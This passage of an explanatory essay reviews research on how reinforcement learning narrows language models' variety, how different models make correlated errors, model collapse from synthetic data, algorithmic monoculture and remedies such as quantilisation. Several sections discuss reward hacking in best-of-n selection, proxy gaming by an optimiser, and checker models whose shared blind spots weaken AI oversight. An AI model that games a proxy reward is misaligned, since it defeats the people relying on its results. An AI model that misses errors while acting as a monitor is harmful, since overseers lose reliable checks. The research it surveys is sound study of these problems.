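A model's entropy may fall only because it has stopped making mistakes, without any loss of ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for lost ability more directly by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six sets of problems.

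The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, with 128 attempts per problem, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models find known solutions more reliably but had reduced the range of problems they could solve at all.

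An example shows how training can increase the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but reduce the share it solves in many. Suppose an untrained model solves every problem 10 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems and the untrained one 10 per cent. With 32 attempts, the trained model solves 50 per cent and the untrained one 97 per cent.

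The untrained models might have reached some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the models' rarest successes. On the hardest solvable problems in one set of school maths questions, the untrained model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On a harder set, the numbers were too small to distinguish the models. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where lucky guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass every test.

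Lin and colleagues' experiment partly supports this view. Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on new problems by about 26 percentage points. The researchers then split the change in the model's parameters into two parts. The first lay along six directions they had found using only the untrained model's answers, without scoring them. This part accounted for about 60 per cent of the gain, which suggests that most of the early improvement came from bringing out habits the model already had. The second part accounted for nearly all the rest. It also made the model better at recovering from errors the researchers had inserted into its reasoning, so training did more than bring out old habits. Even so, Lin and colleagues attribute some of the later improvement to better use of solutions the model could already produce.

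Other experiments suggest that narrowing depends on the training method. When Li and colleagues kept entropy from collapsing, pass@32 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, was 50 per cent higher than with ordinary training. This shows that ordinary training loses coverage it could have kept. It does not refute Yue and colleagues, because they compared trained models with the untrained model, which overtook the trained ones only after many attempts.

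How much the loss matters in practice also depends on who can recognise a right answer. A correct solution that appears once in 200 attempts is useful to a programmer who can run 200 candidate programs through a set of tests, but not to a user who asks one question and gets one reply. Yue and colleagues expected that larger-scale training, better exploration and longer tasks might teach models new kinds of reasoning. Their results describe the training methods of early 2025 and don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

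Barzdukas and colleagues designed a case where the lost behaviour was certain to be needed. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under both labels were identical, and at first the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero because the model no longer answered as Bob.

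The model retained the answers to the B questions but now produced refusals instead. Rewarding it for correct B answers would probably not have helped, because eight refusals all score zero. The researchers designed this model to fail, so it is not evidence of how often ordinary models contain such a Bob.

### When only one strategy is left

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that narrowing can eventually destroy the accuracy it helped to produce. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five versions of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose for a while and then suddenly dropped under all five. It also became increasingly hard to get the models to solve a problem in distinct ways, even when the researchers prompted them to use other methods.

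A *strategy* here means a group of answers that training makes more or less likely together. Two answers belong to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond in nearly the same way when training makes any other answer more or less likely. On a set of 500 problems, the strategies largely matched methods that a person would recognise as different, even though the definition does not mention mathematics.

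Their explanation has two theorems:

- **Training concentrates on one strategy.** As long as accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, nearly all the probability for a given question soon goes to a single strategy, with high probability. The theorem assumes many training and test questions from the same source. It also requires the length of an answer in tokens to be far above 1, far below 1/η and far above the cube root of 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Answers of 3,000 tokens and a learning rate of one in a million satisfy this.
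- **Accuracy requires many strategies.** The number of usable strategies must be at least of the order of m × N^(P − γ). Here N is the number of test questions, P is the accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had at the start. γ is an upper limit on how often a question's possible answers include the correct answer to a different question, and it has to be small.

If m is 4, N is 100 and γ is close to zero, the second expression is 40 at an accuracy of 50 per cent and about 160 at 80 per cent. Higher accuracy therefore requires more strategies, while training reduces their number, and Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy must eventually collapse. The second theorem gives the minimum only up to an unknown constant factor, so we can't use it to calculate when the collapse will happen. It also doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where every question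 has the same four possible answers. Huang and colleagues treat one such test, GPQA, as an exception, because they did not expect concentration to cause a collapse there.

A sudden drop can also have causes other than lost strategies. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) saw a model's accuracy on maths problems fall from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Its answers had grown so long that they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95 to 1 per cent. Once nearly every attempt failed, the groups of attempts contained almost no differences in score, so the model had little to learn from and did not recover.

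Huang and colleagues' remedy, *Mesh Learning*, keeps several strategies in use. Before training, another AI model writes four short hints for each problem, each suggesting a different method without calculations. The model being trained attempts the problem with each hint. An extra term in the objective slows the strategies that have grown fastest since the start of training and strengthens those that have fallen behind, without discouraging all of them from improving together.

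With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning scored 56.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best of the usual methods. The hints alone did not help, since ordinary GRPO scored 43.3 per cent with or without them. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four. But Mesh Learning also came first in the seven other combinations of model and test in the main comparison, and its lead grew with more attempts, as one would expect if it had preserved useful strategies.

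### Which entropy is worth keeping?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that models don't have to give up entropy to become more accurate, so the narrowing may be avoidable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed around that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore describes what happens when nobody controls entropy.

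High entropy does not always go with high accuracy either. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming test, 0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five sets of maths problems.

Yu and colleagues explain why the total is a poor guide. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, the entropy over complete answers is

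H = H(right or wrong) + p × H(right answers) + (1 − p) × H(wrong answers)

Suppose a model gives eight equally likely answers, two of them right by different methods and six wrong. Its entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. If training removes the six wrong answers, entropy falls to ln 2, or 0.69, and the model keeps both methods. If training instead leaves one right answer and one wrong one, entropy also falls to 0.69, but the model has lost a method and still fails half the time.

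One study compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method pushed entropy close to zero early on, yet the larger model still solved 71 per cent of the problems in a standard maths set. The method with the best single-attempt accuracy on that set, 77.2 per cent, solved fewer problems within 64 attempts (92.6 per cent) than two others did (94.0 and 94.8 per cent). In all 12 trained models, entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so reducing it may often remove mostly errors. However, the range of correct solution methods had narrowed in every trained model where the study could measure it. The study ran each training method only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

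Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of training, and Reflection AI reports that its abilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence that models do not soon run out of variation to learn from. It does not rule out narrowing, because single-attempt scores can rise while pass@k at large k falls. But it suggests that developers can maintain reward variance by adding new tasks that the model solves only some of the time. These tasks restore the differences in score that training needs, even if the model has fewer methods for each old task.

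### Comparing the remedies

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiply it by a fixed number β. Huang and colleagues proved that no fixed β prevents concentration in every case. Suppose two strategies are equally common at the start and succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time. If training treats each strategy as a unit, the best policy under the penalty gives them shares in the ratio

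e^(0.9/β) : e^(0.8/β)

The better strategy gets 73 per cent when β is 0.1 and 99.995 per cent when β is 0.01. A larger β preserves the weaker strategy but also holds back improvement everywhere else.

This result depends on treating each strategy as a unit. If the model could learn to separate right answers from wrong ones within each strategy, the penalty would treat all right answers alike. With a β of 0.01, the two strategies would then end up in the ratio 0.9 to 0.8, and both would survive. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed both with and without the penalty.

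Hwang and Hwang point to another weakness in GRPO, which other researchers had already found. GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation of the scores but does not divide the penalty. As the answers become more alike, the standard deviation falls and the reward counts for more relative to the penalty, so the penalty is weakest when the model has already narrowed.

Other remedies control entropy more directly. A constant entropy bonus is simple but hard to set, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes the model erratic. Another option is to change the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. The usual limit is about 20 per cent, so a token at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent is unconstrained because a 20 per cent increase would take it past 100. Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit to 28 per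 cent let the probabilities of rare tokens increase faster and prevented entropy collapse.

Cui and colleagues limit the updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to software for this kind of training, reports that this improved average results over those of GRPO by 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues instead rescale all the updates so that increases in entropy balance decreases.

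Li and colleagues control entropy most precisely. When entropy is below a target range, their method discards the above-average answers and trains the model only on the below-average ones, which spreads probability out. When entropy is too high, it does the opposite. They used this control to compare schedules, and the best one started with high entropy and lowered it gradually. The model went on improving for up to four times as long before it levelled off. But none of these methods distinguishes new ways of solving a problem from new mistakes.

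Rewarding variety among the better answers addresses that weakness. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies training without an answer key, where the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The paper's method, EVOL-RL, gives more reward to majority answers whose reasoning differs from the rest, but never rewards a minority answer more than a majority one. It also includes an entropy bonus and a higher upper limit on updates. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 500 maths problems.

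| Training | Practice problems | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% / 89.6% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 79.3% / 83.2% | 7.2% / 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL without the reward for variety | 79.3% / 88.7% | 11.1% / 34.8% |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8% / 93.8% | 16.1% / 41.9% |

On the practice problems, majority voting alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16, while the full method raised both. Majority voting makes narrowing especially likely because it rewards answers that are already common, so the full method's benefit may be smaller when a computer checks the answers instead.

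Ahmadi and colleagues change the target of training instead. They aim to multiply each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, so that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. In their tests on maths and programming, the trained model did better than the starting model when each was given up to 16 attempts per problem.

Preserving variation can also have a downside. Hwang and Hwang used the same majority-vote training but added a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but pass@1 was lower than without it.

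They also calculated that a developer who acts later needs a stronger pull towards equal probabilities to prevent collapse. In their model of a question with ten possible answers, the strength of the pull must exceed 0.10 when all ten are equally common, and 0.28 once one answer has half the probability. A developer who notices the problem late can instead return to a saved copy of the model, as the seed companies returned to their fertile lines of maize, but must then repeat the training that came after it.

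## Similar AI systems and the risk of failing together

Someone who finds one chatbot repetitive can try another, and a company that doubts one model's answer can use a second model to check it. Both remedies work only if the models differ. Each model could lose variety during training without much harm, as long as different companies' models lost different things.

### Different models, similar answers

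Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a slogan or a poem. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model usually had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

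These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request ought to be. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference value of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from answers to *different* requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other even if they contain quite different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of their similarity.

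Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, but the rest included comparisons to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

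Neither study asked people to do the same tasks. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people in 2025 and found that, on creative tasks, models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some kinds of text, are more varied than the writing they are supposed to match.

### A shared taste for the familiar

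One possible cause is the preferences of the people who rate answers during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer text that feels familiar. They found this preference in existing sets of ratings, even between equally correct answers.

Suppose the reward for an answer is

r = q + α ln p

where q is its quality, p is the probability that the model gave it before this stage of training, and α measures the raters' taste for the familiar. With the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting point, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). The new probability is then proportional to

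p^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β)

If α were zero, two equally good jokes would keep their original proportions. If α/β is 5, the exponent on p is 6, and jokes that started at 60 and 40 per cent end up at 92 and 8. Collecting more ratings would not help, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also reproduce their taste.

This explains how one model narrows. To explain why several models narrow in the same direction, we must also assume that they started from similar text and that their raters had similar tastes. Both assumptions are plausible, since companies draw on much the same web pages, but Zhang and colleagues' result does not establish either. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as further causes, but say they cannot identify the exact causes because companies keep their training methods private.

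### Better stories that are more alike

The sameness can pass from models to the people who use them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote unaided, a third could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

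Stories by writers who were offered five AI ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they were. The writers who had done worst on a creativity test gained most. But stories in both AI groups were closer to their group's average story than unaided stories were to theirs, by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. Unaided stories spanned only about 8 points, so the shift was roughly a tenth of their range.

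Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found the same pattern. AI help raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86.

How people use the model matters too. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment using ideas generated by a model given ten different personas. The stories were about as varied as those of unaided writers. The original loss may have come from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions.

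### Models that make the same mistakes

Readers lose variety when AI models write similar stories, but shared mistakes are a bigger problem for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rises with ability.

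A majority vote does little to remove mistakes that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Even so, 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

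Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, the nine are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Keeping only one model from each developer did not help.

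Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4 to 5.8 independent judges. However, these tests treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. If the models all disagreed with that majority in the same way, this counted as a shared error, but people could not all be wrong by this standard. The comparison therefore probably makes people look more independent than they are.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all got the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems wrong, whereas their pairwise correlations implied about 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

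It would be natural to conclude that a checker should come from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a reason to doubt that this helps much. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims and wrongly accept a proportion p₁ and p₂ of them. The proportion that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20 per cent and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate and leaving ρ alone reduces it to 4.2.

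In their tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. At these levels of error and correlation, a more accurate checker helps more than a more different one.

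### Training on model output

Models may also lose variety by learning from text that other models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen. The first model trains on human writing, the second trains on text from the first, the third trains on text from the second, and so on.

Some information disappears at each step because every sample is finite. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird. A sample of 1,000 passages has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mention of it. If the next model learns only from that sample, it will have no information about the bird, and neither will any model after it. Rare things disappear first, and if the process runs for long enough, every passage will be the same. This is the same process as genetic drift, and it happens even without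 a bad proxy or any selection.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that variety runs out when each model is a bell curve fitted to a sample from the previous one. Each estimate of the variance is correct on average, but the errors multiply from one generation to the next, and their product is usually below its average. With samples of 100, the variance typically shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation and halves in about 70 generations. Real models may also err because they are too simple for the data or do not learn it perfectly.

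In the main experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small language model, each time on text written by the previous version. The models got worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

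Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this work in April 2024, arguing that developers have no reason to throw old data away. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the new text joins the old, the error grows as

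1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. They found the same contrast in small language models and in models that generate images and molecules.

Later work mostly supports this reply but qualifies it. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues considered a developer who keeps all the data but can train on only a fixed amount, so that human text makes up a shrinking share of each sample. Their models got worse gradually, without the runaway decline. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in some statistical models even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the result. So the risk looks more like slower progress than collapse. However, these studies mostly measure average error, which barely changes when rare items are lost.

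When people choose which outputs to keep, they introduce selection. Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that if each model trains only on its predecessor's most popular outputs, the average reward rises towards its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero, as in the replicator equation. Mixing in real data prevents this too.

### The argument for a catastrophe

Some researchers worry that similarity between AI systems could lead to something much worse than dull stories. The argument has four premises:

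1. Developers select AI systems on the same proxies, so the systems share flaws.
2. People rely on these systems for things they cannot do without.
3. A shared flaw makes the systems fail everywhere at once.
4. By then the alternatives have gone, so nobody can switch to something else.

The 1970 corn blight is a precedent for the first three. The fourth did not hold then, so the crop recovered within about a year.

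There is good evidence that models share mistakes, but much less evidence that selection on the same proxies is the cause. Shared training data or hard questions could produce the same correlations. The tests are also mostly exam questions and short judgements, which don't measure whether models share the kind of flaw that could cause a disaster, such as a weakness that one attacker could use against all of them. As models improve, they may make far fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

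On the second premise, Gorbett and colleagues point out that language models are now used to grade tests, filter training data, supply the rewards for training other models and monitor models in use. A blind spot shared by these models could therefore be passed on to the next generation. But a service can use AI heavily without depending on it. A hospital that uses AI to write its letters can go back to typing them, but a hospital that has replaced the staff who read its scans may be unable to go back for years. It is still conjecture that essential services will become dependent in this way.

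### Would a shared flaw fail everywhere at once?

Economists call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that monoculture can make everyone worse off even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm and the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 4 and 0 to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. An algorithm ranks the candidates correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise puts them in a random order. Each firm's own staff rank them correctly only 76 per cent of the time, but the two firms' staff make their errors independently. The table gives a firm's average gain.

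| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.56 | 6.49 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.71 | 6.53 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 6.53, less than the 6.56 each would get if both relied on their staff. When the shared ranking is wrong, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own staff might have noticed a good candidate the first firm missed. The loss in this example is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm were somewhat more accurate.

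Kim and colleagues looked for such effects in a simulation with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model rated highest. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of them were unfairly excluded.

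In a second simulation, each firm could fill only one post. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

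Identical AI agents can also compete for the same resource even when their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told nine agents that a server was working again. It had room for six jobs, and a second server had room for two. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the recovered server, so they completed six jobs when they could have completed eight. Agents based on two other models spread out more when each received a different number, even without instructions for using it.

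In a more extreme case, identical agents all die out together. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of AI agents in which only those that take the rewarded action are copied. The environment rewards completing a task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the rest. A single agent does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, so it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies choose the task and 20 per cent the rule. This is bet-hedging, as in the desert plants that leave some seeds dormant. The result assumes that a wrong choice is always fatal.

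Systems that share a flaw fail at the same moment only if something triggers it in all of them at once. A wrong belief about an obscure drug will harm patients in different places over many years, and somebody may correct it after the first few cases. But a faulty software update can reach every user within an hour. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

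The main objection to this premise is that shared systems are easier to test and repair, and the same event illustrates this. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and about 99 per cent of the affected systems were back online within ten days, although people had to repair many of them by hand. If every airline had used its own security software, there would have been hundreds of products to maintain, most with fewer people looking for faults.

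Suppose 100 hospitals can either share one well-tested system that fails once in 100 years or each run their own, which fails once in 20 years. With separate systems, an average of five hospitals have a failure each year. The shared system reduces that average to one, but all 100 hospitals fail together once a century. If the harm from losing every hospital is 100 times the harm from losing one, the shared system is clearly better. It is worse only if the harm is more than 500 times as great, which is possible because patients can go to another hospital when one fails but not when they all do. The case against sharing a system therefore depends on how steeply the harm rises with the number of simultaneous failures, and it is much stronger for hospitals than for story ideas.

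### Would the alternatives be gone?

If the fourth premise holds, a temporary failure would become a lasting one. It is the least certain of the four for software. A company can store a copy of an old model for almost nothing and run it again years later, which nobody can do with an old forest. The premise is more plausible for people's skills and beliefs.

In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed the *lock-in hypothesis*. Language models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. The users then write more text expressing these beliefs, and the next models learn from it. Over many rounds, the population could lose its minority views and settle on a false belief, because users and models each treat the other's agreement as new evidence.

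The hypothesis has some support. Simulated groups behaved this way, and in records of real conversations with GPT models, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. But a new version may also attract different users or be used for different tasks, which could produce the same drop. A fall in diversity also doesn't show that anyone has locked in a false belief. People still argue with each other and see their predictions fail, and either can break the loop.

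Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2024) responded to John and colleagues' paper in a commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*. They argue that a varied and changing pool of agents limits proxy failure, and that using many separate proxies helps keep the pool varied. They therefore warn against concentrating intelligence in one place. Their case rests on examples from a range of scales, not on measurements of AI systems, so it supports the warning but does not establish how great the danger is.

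One reply is that AI can easily produce new variety. The ten characters in the story experiment are an example, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. Fine-tuning can also bring a model's variety closer to that of human writing. If lost ideas are this easy to regenerate, the fourth premise does not hold for them.

However, models that give varied answers can still make the same mistakes. When Kohli reworded the instructions to the nine judges or made their answers more random, the panel was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. A prompt can easily get a model to compare time to a pickpocket instead of a river, but these prompts did not stop the models from all missing the same errors. The reply is therefore convincing for ideas and styles, but much weaker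 for the backups that would matter in a disaster.

A second reply is that many separate agents can do worse than one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one of their four settings, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. In larger teams, fewer of the agents did anything.

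Better organisation removed much of this disadvantage. Adding an agent to direct the others improved teams of every size. In another setting, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent achieved 84.3 per cent without those instructions. The experiment is evidence that separate agents need rules for working together, not that one agent will always do better.

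It also compared many agents with one, but each team consisted of copies of a single model, so it did not compare varied agents with similar ones. The varied pool that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend might be harder to coordinate, but its agents might be less likely to miss the same patient. The agent that served everyone never broke down during the tests, so its score does not reflect what would happen if it did.

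## Ways to optimise without losing variation

A regulator can keep improving a proxy without eliminating every alternative, but it has to give up some immediate gain, as the farmer gave up 0.1 a year to keep a second variety. Methods differ greatly in how much gain they give up and how much variation they preserve.

### Optimising less

The simplest method is to stop optimising early. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n and some similar methods, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. If quality rises and then falls, it has a single peak, which they call the *hacking threshold*. Their algorithm finds this peak, but it needs a sample of answers with true scores as well as proxy scores.

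A developer can also keep n fixed but favour the top score less strongly. In *soft* best-of-n, an answer with score r has a chance of selection proportional to e^(λr). If three answers score 1, 0.9 and 0.2 and λ is 10, their chances are about 73, 27 and 0.02 per cent, so a small overestimate no longer determines which answer is chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Moderate softness gave better outcomes than always taking the top score, but the paper describes the benefit as modest, and no single setting was best on both its measures under every type of error.

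*Quantilisation* sets a fixed limit on the risk. A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of some ordinary range of actions, such as those a person might take. Suppose people have drawn up 1,000 business plans. The forecast profit is correct for 999 of them, and these profits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. The remaining plan has the highest forecast but would lose £20 million.

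| Choice | Chance of the bad plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% | −£0.02 million |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | +£1.5 million |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | +£0.4 million |
| The top plan | 100% | −£20 million |

Picking at random from the top tenth of plans makes any given plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking at random from all of them, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times. Jessica Taylor proved this bound at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. But a quantiliser seldom picks the best honest plan, which would have made about £3.2 million.

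The bound is only as good as the list of ordinary actions, and it weakens with repetition. Choosing from the top tenth of the list ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it would be if each choice were made from the whole list.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee only when people's ordinary behaviour is reasonably safe and there is a limit on how far the proxy can *under*estimate an action. If only overestimates have a limit, either copying people or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither overestimates nor underestimates have a limit, only copying people gives any guarantee.

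Carey then trained programs on recordings of people playing three simple games. In one, the player moves a hopping robot, and the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward. The program that optimised this proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimisers in all three games. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, when it used the top 1 per cent of recordings. In the other two games, quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation.

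These methods protect mainly against a bad proxy. Whether they also preserve variation depends on what happens to the rejected options. A firm that picks one plan from the top tenth of 1,000 still has the other 999, but when a breeder keeps only the top tenth of a flock, the other birds leave no offspring. Similarly, best-of-n leaves a language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning alters it. A developer can therefore keep a model's variety by selecting among its answers when someone uses it instead of during training, but must then generate n answers to every request.

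### Rewarding difference

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed *novelty search*, a method for evolving programs. It selects the programs that behave least like earlier ones, without scoring their progress towards a goal.

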